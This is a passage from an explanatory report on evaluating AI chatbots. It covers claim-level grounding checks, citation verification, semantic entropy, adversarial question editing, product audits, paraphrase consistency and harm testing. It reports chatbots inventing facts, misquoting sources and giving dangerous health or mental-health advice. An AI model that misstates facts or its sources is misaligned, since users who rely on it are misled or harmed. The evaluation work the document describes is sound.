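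Suppose a customer bought a toaster on 15 May, and the refund assistant tells her, "You can return it until 14 June. Bring your receipt, and we'll pay the postage." This contains three claims:

1. She can return the toaster until 14 June.
2. She needs her receipt.
3. The shop pays the postage.

The checker looks for the relevant passage of the policy and marks each claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. The 30-day rule supports the claim about the date, and the receipt requirement supports the claim about the receipt, but the policy contains nothing about postage. Two of the three claims are supported, so the reply is 67 percent grounded. The shop may still fail the whole reply, because a customer who relies on the postage promise could lose money.

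Counting unsupported claims can give a very different result from counting the replies that contain them. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, checked 1,000 replies to questions designed to provoke errors. They extracted 3,821 claims and found that the sources did not support 35 percent of them, but 58 percent of the replies contained at least one unsupported claim.

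Splitting an answer into claims can also introduce mistakes. Which?, a British consumer organisation, found that Copilot misleadingly told users they are always entitled to a full refund if a flight is cancelled or delayed. A checker that shortened this to "passengers can get a refund for a cancelled flight" would have removed the part that made it wrong. Each claim has to keep its conditions, dates and words such as "always" or "only".

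Checking thousands of claims by hand is slow, so companies often use software. One option is a small classifier, a model trained only to judge whether a text supports a statement. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (Zhang, Wang and Meng, 2025) reports that a classifier called HHEM cut the time for an evaluation from 8 hours to 10 minutes. The most accurate version was right 82.2 percent of the time. It had trouble with summaries that contained a single local error, and it did better when it checked smaller pieces of text.

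A larger model can also check the output, although model judges make mistakes too. It does better when given good evidence. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models tried to predict the ratings that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had given to more than 6,000 political claims. As the title indicates, the models did poorly alone and curated evidence helped. A shop should therefore give its checker the relevant passage of the policy instead of asking it whether the reply "sounds right".

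### Checking citations

Many products cite web pages, and users may take the links as proof that an answer is sound. A tester should open each link, look for the claim on the page and decide whether the page is a suitable source, because a working link can lead to a page that doesn't contain the claim or isn't reliable.

In May 2025, the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT who the pope was, and it named Francis, who had died in April. One of its citations led to the Wikipedia article about Yle, which did not contain the claim. Software that only checks whether links work would have passed that citation.

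Quotations are easier to check, because software can search the cited page for the exact words. Perplexity, an AI search product, quoted the union leader Sharon Graham as criticizing "drastic pay reductions", but in the BBC article it cited, she complained of "savage pay cuts". In the EBU study, 1,053 answers contained quotations, and journalists found significant problems with the quotations in 12 percent of those answers. A simple text search would have flagged many of these problems.

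Deciding whether a source is suitable takes more judgement than checking a quotation or a link. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Google's Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment as if it were news. It also slightly misquoted the segment and linked to an unrelated video. Text searches could have caught those two errors, but the tester had to know that the programme was a comedy to recognise that it was an unsuitable source.

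### Measuring disagreement between answers

A tester who has neither a known answer nor a source to check against can still ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. If a model is making up a detail, the detail may change each time. Kalai and colleagues asked one model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues use a language model to group the answers by meaning, because simply comparing the words would exaggerate the disagreement. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "the customer pays the postage" and "postage is at your own expense" do. The method then calculates the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the answers spread across them.

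Suppose a tester asks the refund assistant ten times who pays for return postage. Five answers mean that the customer pays, three mean that the shop pays and two mean that the shop pays only for faulty goods. To calculate the entropy, she multiplies each group's share by the base-2 logarithm of that share, adds the results and reverses the sign:

−(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 1.49 bits

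If all ten answers had the same meaning, the entropy would be zero, even if their wording differed. High entropy means the assistant is probably guessing, and the shop could have it decline to answer in such cases.

The method cannot detect a mistake the model repeats every time. If the refund assistant reads an outdated policy and gives the same wrong period in all ten answers, the entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues accepted this limit and aimed only at arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. Ganesh and Shokri (2026) conclude in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that detection techniques pick up consistency, not correctness, which suggests that the limit matters a great deal. Repeating a question in the same wording also misses errors that appear only when a user phrases it differently.

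Lee and colleagues found a similar weakness in a related measure, which compares how much a model's answers vary in meaning with how much doubt they express. Across 2,200 answers, the measure barely correlated with a model judge's ratings of how badly each answer hallucinated (0.07 and 0.14 for two types of hallucination, where 1 would be a perfect match). Some models repeated the same unsupported statement every time, and others expressed doubt while making things up. Agreement among a model's answers is therefore not a good reason to trust them, although disagreement is still a useful reason to inspect them.

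### Stress tests aimed at one model

A fixed set of questions may miss a particular model's weak points. Lee and colleagues built a system that searches for these weak points. The model under test receives a question and a source text and writes an answer. A model judge scores the severity of hallucination in the answer from 0 to 100 and explains the score. An editing model then rewrites the question to provoke a worse answer, and the cycle repeats. From the second round, the model under test also receives the criticism of its last answer and an instruction to hallucinate less.

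For the refund assistant, the process might begin with the question "According to the policy, how long do I have to return a lamp?" A later version might be "Why did the shop choose 30 days, and how do staff decide on exceptions?" The policy doesn't explain either, so the assistant should say it doesn't know. Real customers could easily ask a similar question without meaning to trick it.

In the main experiment, which used the small model Mistral-7B and 500 starting questions, editing the questions raised the average score for unsupported additions from 25 to 82. Part of that rise came from questions that had become unfair, for instance because the editor had removed text the model needed. The researchers therefore checked whether the edited questions were still answerable and faithful to the source. Among 219 that passed, the model still made unsupported claims on 89, so the system had found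 real weaknesses in the model.

Five models had similar average scores on a set of 200 edited questions, but each did badly on different questions. The correlations between their scores on individual questions ranged from 0.04 to 0.19. If the shop replaced its model, its old stress test would still be difficult but might miss the new model's worst failures, so the shop would have to run the search again. The scores do not measure how often ordinary customers will see a hallucination, because the system keeps the worst answer it can find.

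### Audits of released products

Outside organisations have used these methods to test chatbots already in public use. The EBU ran the largest international study of chatbots' answers to news questions. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Copilot, Gemini (running Gemini 2.5 Flash) and Perplexity. Journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion. The main results come from 2,709 answers to 30 questions that every broadcaster used.

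The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of these answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 percent of answers, while 20 percent had major problems with accuracy. The 45 percent may therefore include answers that were true but cited a page that did not support them. Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing, compared with 30 to 37 percent for the other three products. All four had major accuracy problems in 18 to 22 percent of their answers.

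The questions affected the results. Excluding sourcing problems, 48 percent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The broadcasters also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' material where possible. Few ordinary users do this, and it may have made sourcing harder. The graders worked for news organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. That is a reason to look closely at their judgements of tone or context, but it matters less for plain errors such as naming the wrong pope.

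The BBC had run an earlier round in December 2024, so its results from the two rounds can be roughly compared. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 percent of 362 to 37 percent of 237, a drop that chance alone would rarely produce. This improvement came even though the BBC had switched from paid to free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity. Accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 percent, a difference that chance could explain.

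The assistants in the EBU study declined only 17 of 3,113 questions. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, also saw refusals fall in its tests of false news claims. Chatbots declined 31 percent of its prompts in August 2024 and none a year later, when 35 percent of their answers were wrong. In August 2026, it tested false stories spread by foreign governments. Chatbots mostly rejected them and did better than search engines, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), while the AI summaries at the top of search results did worse. The two tests covered different kinds of falsehood, so they don't measure how much chatbots improved.

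Chatbots also gave poor health answers in a BMJ Open study. In February 2025, researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They judged 30 percent of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 20 percent highly problematic, meaning that the advice could plausibly lead someone to an ineffective treatment or to harm. BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) reports that the chatbots declined only two questions and that none produced a fully accurate list of references.

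The researchers designed their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and acknowledged that this may have overstated how common bad answers are. Open-ended questions accounted for 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. The chatbots were also more than a year old when the results became public in 2026. The study is good evidence that those chatbots could give dangerous advice, but not that half of the health answers people receive today are problematic.

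More recently, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, tested newer models by asking chatbots about fake images and false claims that were spreading online. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. ChatGPT and three Gemini models dated a video of a September 2025 march to May 2026. Full Fact repeated questions after publishing its corrections, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still got the date of the march wrong. OpenAI and Google raised objections, and the design limits what the results can show. Full Fact reached the models through the interface that software developers use, so the public apps may behave differently. It also chose subjects on which false claims were already circulating, so the results do not give an error rate for ordinary questions.

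The charity's next project was closer to a routine product test. Every day for ten weeks, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions, on subjects from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate and that none repeated the main false claims about the most sensitive subjects. But the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, or gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. A shop with different rules for its branches and its website should test whether its chatbot confuses them.

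In 2026 audits of AI answers about elections, the reported rate of flawed answers depended heavily on what the auditors counted as a flaw. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, put 3,136 questions about news and current affairs to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Its report, *Introducing NewsBench*, gives a 90 percent chance that an answer about the American midterm elections will be flawed, where flaws include political bias and citations to foreign state media. Nearly 36 percent of the election answers contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

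Practical questions about how to vote produced fewer errors. In September, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, reported in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026) that 6 percent of answers to general questions in English were inaccurate, another 6 percent were outdated, and a further 16 percent were incomplete or unclear. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day. The largest of these audits covered 151,872 answers from seven products. It found substantial differences in accuracy between products and significant gaps between answers in English and Spanish (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*).

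The States United study, described by CyberScoop, found no errors when it retested two models in 2026 on voting in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. Yet ChatGPT's lists of candidates in the primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9 percent of the time. Every name on an incomplete list can be correct, so a checker that examines only the claims in the answer will pass it. To catch the omission, the tester needs a full list of candidates and must count missing names as failures.

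## Why do similar questions get different answers, and how is this measured?

Eleven journalists asked New York City's business chatbot the same question about housing vouchers, and only one got the right answer. A tester who asked once and got that answer would have missed the problem. Testers therefore ask each question many times and in many wordings. They also try to find out why the answers differ, because the fix depends on the cause.

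### Where the differences come from

The most familiar cause of inconsistent answers is random sampling. In a chatbot that only produces text, it may change only the phrasing, but it matters more when the product can take actions. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that gets the same message several times. In one run it asks a clarifying question, in another it checks the customer's account, and in a third it recommends passing the case to a person. Each step changes what the model reads next, so one different token can lead to a different decision about a refund.

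Even with sampling turned off (temperature zero), a model can produce different answers to the same prompt, because server load changes the batch size, which affects how numbers are rounded. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model 1,000 times with this setting and got 80 different replies. All of them began with the same 102 tokens, then differed on the physicist's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 replies and "New York City" in eight. After the company changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 replies were the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

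Both birthplaces are correct, but rounding can also change whether an answer is right. The risk is greatest in models that reason at length, because a tiny early difference can change the reasoning that follows, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which accuracy on a mathematics test varied by up to 9 percent across 12 combinations of hardware and batch settings.

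Another cause is the wording, order and format of the prompt. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which trivial formatting changes shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Even an irrelevant sentence can have an effect. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put neutral remarks before test questions, such as a comment that artists can release an EP in any year of their career, and measured how much the answers changed.

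Conversation history changes the input too. Two customers may both type "Can I return it?" when one has been discussing a kettle she bought last week and the other a sofa he bought in spring. Hydari and Iqbal say the input also depends on the product's memory, the documents it retrieves and the live data it looks up. If the order database has changed since yesterday, the model receives a different prompt even when the customer types the same words.

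Finally, the product may have changed without notice. The provider may have replaced the model, or the shop may have edited the system prompt. New chips, drivers or software libraries can also alter the arithmetic, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). A customer who gets different answers on Monday and Tuesday can't tell whether the product was updated or the answer varied by chance. The same problem arose with America.gov's two replies about the 2020 election.

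A customer meets nearly all of these causes at once. Her wording, her earlier messages, the random choices and the version running that day may all differ from the next customer's. Rounding affects her as well, but she is unlikely to notice it in a product that samples anyway. Prompt format is mostly the shop's concern, since the shop's software assembles the full prompt. A tester can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time:

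| Cause | What the tester changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Nothing: she repeats the question in new conversations | Wording, history, version |
| Rounding | The time of day, and so the server's load | Wording, history, version, temperature at zero |
| Wording, order or format | The prompt, with several runs of each form | History, version |
| Conversation history | The earlier messages, with several runs of each | The final question, version |
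| Silent updates | The date, with several runs each time | The full set of questions |

Most rows need several runs. If the tester runs each of two wordings only once and the answers differ, the difference could come from either the wording or random sampling.

### Building a paraphrase set

Testers measure the effect of wording with a paraphrase set, a group of questions with the same meaning but different wording. For the refund assistant, one set might contain "How long do I have to return a lamp?" and "What is the time limit for sending a lamp back?" It should leave out "How long do I have to return a faulty lamp?" The shop may treat faulty goods differently, so a tester who included that question might record a correct answer as an inconsistency.

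Faghih and colleagues built their sets from 2,781 questions in four public test sets. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA contain factual questions, and GSM8K and MATH-500 contain mathematics problems. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, rewrote each question several times, following hints such as to reorder the clauses, use synonyms or sound more casual. Each rewritten question then had to pass three checks:

1. It had to share less than 80 percent of its words with the original, counted against the shorter of the two. "How long do I have to return the lamp?" shares eight of its nine words with the first lamp question, or 89 percent, so it would fail as a near copy.
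2. GPT-4.1-mini, now acting as a judge, had to agree that the two questions asked for exactly the same thing.
3. A separate, smaller model had to find that each question implied the other.

Five people then judged about 1,250 of the resulting pairs and agreed with the software on 92 to 98 percent of them, depending on the test set. Even small error rates add up within a set of paraphrases. On GSM8K, where agreement was 92.4 percent and each question had about eight paraphrases, nearly half of the sets would contain at least one doubtful paraphrase if the errors were randomly scattered.

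The researchers repeated the GSM8K test with a stricter paraphrase filter, which required a second judge, GPT-5, to agree. The overall pattern held, but GPT-4.1's share of questions whose result changed with the wording fell from 3.1 to 2.0 percent, so flawed paraphrases may explain part of the inconsistency measured in the stronger models. The weakest model's share rose slightly, from 17.7 to 18.8 percent. A shop with only 50 questions can avoid most of this problem by having someone read every paraphrase.

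### Stable scores, unstable answers

Faghih and colleagues tested every wording on 13 models with sampling turned off. Changing the wording mostly moved average accuracy by 0 to 5 percentage points, but individual answers were much less stable. For up to 23 percent of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings. For example, a model might answer the original correctly but get most of the other wordings wrong. Up to 47 percent of paraphrase sets contained conflicting results.

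An average score can stay the same while many individual results change, because the changes cancel out. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. When the questions are reworded, it gets 10 of those 80 wrong but 10 of the other 20 right. It still scores 80, although 20 results have changed. Similarly, Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model, got the same score on TruthfulQA by majority vote as on the original wording, yet 23 percent of its results had changed.

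The highest figures came from small Qwen-3 models. For GPT-4.1, the result changed on 3 to 14 percent of questions, and 8 to 30 percent of sets contained a conflict, depending on the test. On the factual questions, a conflict could also mean that the model answered one wording and declined to answer another. A customer who gets "I don't know" can ask the staff, so this does less harm than two contradictory promises. All 13 models were old by late 2026, so the percentages do not describe current products.

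The experiment probably did not fully separate the effect of wording from other causes. The Feynman test showed that a model can give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, so rounding may have caused some of the changes. Asking the question several times in its original wording would have shown how many.

The researchers also counted the questions that a model answered correctly in at least one wording, and took this as a sign that the model had the knowledge but could not reliably retrieve it. This inference is reasonable for a question with thousands of possible answers, where lucky guesses are rare. It would not work for a yes-or-no question such as "Can I return a lamp after 35 days?", because an assistant guessing at random would get at least one of nine wordings right 99.8 percent of the time.

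Larger models were more consistent, and so were models that reasoned step by step before answering. The researchers also had each model paraphrase the question before answering it. On a sample of SimpleQA questions, six of seven models then answered more questions correctly. But GPT-3.5's share of correct answers rose only from 9 to 12 percent, while its share of wrong answers rose from 40 to 68 percent, because it declined far fewer questions.

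### Counting repeated attempts

Two measures summarise what happens when a tester asks the same question repeatedly. pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* are correct. If a tester runs a question *n* times and *c* of the answers are correct, she can estimate them as follows:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

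C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Suppose the refund assistant answers a question correctly in 5 of 6 runs. Its score on a single try is 5/6, or 83 percent. There are C(6, 4) = 15 ways to choose four of the six runs. Every choice includes at least one correct answer, so pass@4 is 100 percent. All four answers are correct in only 5 of the 15 choices, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33 percent.

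A simpler method would be to raise 5/6 to the fourth power, which gives 48 percent. Averaged over many questions, this method overstates a product's reliability, while the formula above does not. Even with that formula, six runs are too few to say much about any one question.

The right measure depends on how people use the product. A programmer who asks for four versions of some code and can test each one needs only one that works, so pass@4 suits her. A customer asking about a refund gets one answer and may have no way to check it. The shop needs every customer to get a correct answer, so pass^k is the better measure. Even if each answer has a 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that 100 customers all get a correct one is about 37 percent.

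pass^k measures reliable correctness, which is narrower than consistency. An assistant that always gives the wrong period is perfectly consistent and scores zero. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures consistency separately, by whether an agent succeeds every time or fails every time at the same task.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google team wrote 136 families of four questions. The questions in each family test the same skill but differ in details such as names, order or layout. Their correct answers may also differ, so a family is not strictly a set of paraphrases.

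The team asked 18 models each question six times. On a single try, the top five were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. The strictest measure multiplies the pass^4 scores of the four questions in a family to give the chance that all 16 answers are right. On this measure, the top five averaged 85.8 percent. Their scores ranged from 80.5 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The lowest-ranked model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, got 69 percent right on a single try but only 19 percent on the strictest measure.

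Scores inevitably fall somewhat when a test requires 16 correct answers instead of one. If each answer had an independent 97 percent chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 61 percent of the time. The leading models did much better than that because their mistakes clustered on a few questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8 percent of single tries and scored 97.5 percent on pass^4, so repeating a question almost never changed whether it answered correctly. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest came from questions that it got right only sometimes.

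Small changes to a question could greatly affect whether models answered it correctly. On one spatial reasoning question with four versions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which accounted for 78 of the 89 wrong answers across all four. A tester who had tried only one of the other three versions would probably have missed the weakness.

Errors in visual perception made up 73 percent of wrong answers. On families without images, the top nine models scored between 83 and 97 percent on the strictest measure. Those scores are a closer comparison for a text chatbot like the refund assistant. Longer reasoning helped more with text than with images. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort lifted its score from 55 to 98 percent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67 to 70 percent on vision.

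These figures don't measure how often people get wrong answers in everyday use, because the team kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed. Suppose the shop writes 1,000 easy questions and keeps only the 50 that its current assistant fails. A new assistant that fails 5 of those 50 fails 10 percent of the test, but those 5 are only 0.5 percent of the original 1,000. The new assistant may also fail some of the 950 discarded questions, which the test leaves out.

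The selection could also affect comparisons between companies. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so those models' failures did not influence which questions it picked. But the panel eventually included three models from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share their predecessors' weaknesses, the questions may be slightly harder for Google's and Anthropic's models, and small gaps between companies mean little.

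People also made mistakes on these questions. Four people working without tools answered the first question in each family and got 91 percent right, even after the team dropped questions that more than one of the four got wrong. Nobody answered the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8 percent.

### Errors that stay and errors that come and go

In a single test, an error that a model always makes looks the same as one it makes occasionally. Ganesh and Shokri give an example from Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. On a question about a pregnant patient who may have Lyme disease, two small Llama models chose the same wrong answer. When the researchers shuffled the options, one model switched between answers, while the other kept choosing tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy.

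Ganesh and Shokri sort questions by the chance that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt produce the same answer, and count a question as stable if that chance is at least 0.8. Suppose the refund assistant answers "30 days" for nine of ten wordings and "60 days" for the tenth. The chance of a match is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the question counts as stable. If the split were eight to two, the chance would be 0.68 and the question would count as unstable. They would distrust an unstable answer even when it is correct, because the next customer's wording might produce the wrong one.

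Two models can be equally accurate but differ in how consistently they answer. On Med-HALT, Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both got about 35 percent of questions right, but shuffling the options changed the first model's choice on 61 percent of questions and the second's on 31 percent. Errors were mostly stable on TruthfulQA, which is built around popular misconceptions, while Med-HALT produced many more unstable ones. The models were old and the questions were multiple choice, so the mix of stable and unstable errors may be different in current chatbots.

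Errors that come and go suggest that the model is guessing. The shop can have the assistant decline to answer when semantic entropy is high, or ask the model the same question several times and give the customer only the most common answer. If a yes-or-no answer is right 70 percent of the time, the majority of five independent answers is right 84 percent of the time. But if it is right only 30 percent of the time, voting lowers that to 16 percent.

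Neither remedy helps when the model makes the same mistake every time. The shop then needs a source outside the model, such as a correct policy document or a person who checks the answer. Supplying documents can create a new inconsistency, though. When Ganesh and Shokri added a search step, errors became less common overall, but many of the remaining stable errors turned unstable because different wordings retrieved different documents. For example, "Can I return this?" might retrieve the shop's returns policy, while "Can I send this back?" retrieves the page on delivery charges. A tester should therefore check which passage each wording retrieves, as well as the final answer.

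### Why a consistent answer may still be wrong

Consistency is some evidence that an answer is correct, but how strong that evidence is varies by subject. Wu and colleagues asked 16 models the same questions with and without neutral remarks in front, 30 times each way, and scored how little the answers shifted. They then measured how well this score separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.92 on simple arithmetic and 0.82 on short factual questions, but only 0.60 on high-school statistics.

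As models improve, stable errors may also become a larger share of all errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took wrong answers from several families of models and sampled each question 15 more times. In larger models, errors that varied between samples were much rarer, while errors with the same meaning every time were about as common or slightly more so. On the same scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 at detecting the varying errors but 0.36 to 0.54 at detecting the repeated ones, which is too low to be useful.

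A second model can help because different models often make different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated one. Tan and colleagues improved detection by using a second model's internal signals, but a shop that rents its models usually can't see those signals. The shop could still compare the two models' answers and send disagreements to staff. This would not catch errors caused by an outdated returns policy, since both models would read the same document.

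### When different answers are acceptable

Some variation does no harm, and some is useful. Faghih and colleagues accept variation in summaries and creative writing, and *Stochastic CHAOS* argues against making models fully deterministic. A customer who asks the refund assistant for gift ideas twice may be glad to get new ones. The assistant can also phrase the returns policy differently each time, and requiring identical wording might make it repeat a wrong answer every time.

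An agent may also take different routes to the same result. The refund assistant could start by asking for the order number or by looking up the customer's account. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* treats the route separately from the outcome, but warns that varying routes make an agent harder to audit.

Context can justify a different emphasis, but not contradictory facts. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the EBU study, reports the answers broadcasters got when they asked whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that he was mainly targeting Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told VRT, in Belgium, that he was mainly targeting the European Union. Explaining the effects on the user's own country is helpful, but the two answers can't both be right about the main target. Because they came from different products,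 the example only suggests that the user's nationality shaped the answers. A proper test would ask one product the same question several times for each nationality.

Sometimes answers differ because the question has more than one reasonable reading. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates ambiguous instructions from randomness and from changes in an agent's plan. Suppose a customer who bought a kettle and a lamp in separate orders today writes, "Refund my order from today." If the assistant picks the kettle in one run and the lamp in another, making it always pick the kettle would not fix the problem. The assistant should ask which order the customer means, and the tester should check that it asks every time.

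## How can harm to users be tested for before release?

Testing for harm means asking what could happen to a customer who follows the assistant's reply. The refund assistant's advice to keep using a heater that smells of burning would pass any check of the return period, and a consistency test might also miss the problem because the assistant might give the same advice every time.

People ask general chatbots more serious questions than they ask a shop's assistant. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, almost half had done so. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), users asked what they should do in their own lives in about 6 percent of sampled conversations.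 Some of these conversations were about medication doses, infant care, immigration or credit card debt.

### Why tests for malicious users miss ordinary harm

In a typical safety test, the tester asks for something dangerous, such as instructions for a weapon, and counts a refusal as a pass. A test like this would not include the question from the customer with the heater, because she means no harm and asks for nothing the assistant should refuse.

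Harm can also come from behaviour that is usually good. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out that reassurance and empathy can reinforce a mental illness. If a chatbot tells an anxious person once that it is fine to skip a party, that may be kind, but if it does so every week, it may help them avoid other people altogether.

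The same reply can be safe for one user and dangerous for another, as with Tessa's calorie targets. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with health and finance questions modelled on Reddit posts. The researchers collected replies from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had people with professional experience in each field write profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A model judge then rated each reply's safety from 1 to 7, once without the user's profile and once with it. For highly vulnerable users, adding the profile lowered the rating from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe").

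The gap remained even when the question included up to five facts about the user. The researchers did not check the judge against human experts, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The result is still a good reason to give graders a description of the user as well as the reply.

### Ranking harms by severity and frequency

A team can begin by listing what could go wrong, how badly each failure would hurt someone and how often it is likely to happen. For the refund assistant, dangerous safety advice would be severe but rare, while a wrong deadline would do customers less harm and happen more often. *LLM Harms* (2025) suggests setting thresholds by context, such as zero tolerance for grave failures in critical uses and monitoring for moderate harms that occur regularly.

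Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a medical test around the severity of possible harm. They took 100 cases from questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, altering details to protect patients. They listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take across these cases, and three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9. A 9 meant that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 meant that taking it could. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors agreed.

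Across 20 recent models and four specialised clinical tools, following the advice could have severely harmed the patient in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an urgent test. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the reply implied it without stating it. The questions came from doctors, so the percentages do not describe the advice patients get from a consumer chatbot.

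Testers should count severe failures separately because an average score hides them. Suppose a team grades 10,000 replies from 0 to 100. It gives 95 points to 9,990 of them and 0 to the other ten, which encourage self-harm. The average is 94.9, almost the same as if there had been no harmful replies. In the next version, the ordinary replies score 96, but 30 replies encourage self-harm and score 0. The average rises to 95.7 even though the number of harmful replies has tripled.

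If the product wrote 100 million replies a day and the test resembled real use, harmful replies would increase from 100,000 to 300,000 a day. A team can prevent this by setting a separate limit on severe failures that applies regardless of the average score.

### How many users show signs of crisis

To estimate how often a rare harm could occur, a company has to know how many of its users are at risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave these estimates for ChatGPT:

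| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including suicidal thoughts and indirect signs |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, when OpenAI published *An update on our mental health-related work*, and more than a billion by September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the same share of users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent as in 2025, that would be about 1.5 million people a week. This is an estimate of how many users may be in trouble, not of how many replies are harmful.

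The estimates are uncertain because even an accurate detector's flags are often wrong when the signs it detects are rare. Suppose software checks a million users, of whom 700 show signs of psychosis or mania. If it catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else, it flags 630 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly.

OpenAI therefore also tests its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of the three areas. In October 2025 its automatic graders judged that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 92 percent of the mental health conversations, up from 27 percent for the previous version. The score rose from 77 to 91 percent on self-harm and from 50 to 97 percent on emotional reliance. OpenAI had picked conversations likely to provoke failures, so the remaining 3 to 9 percent is not the failure rate in ordinary use. OpenAI also defined the intended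 behaviour itself. Outside clinicians gave some support for the improvement, finding 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o.

### Grading conversations against clinicians' rubrics

OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, has 5,000 health conversations, most of them synthetic. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote a rubric (a list of criteria for grading an answer) for each conversation. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports that the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total.

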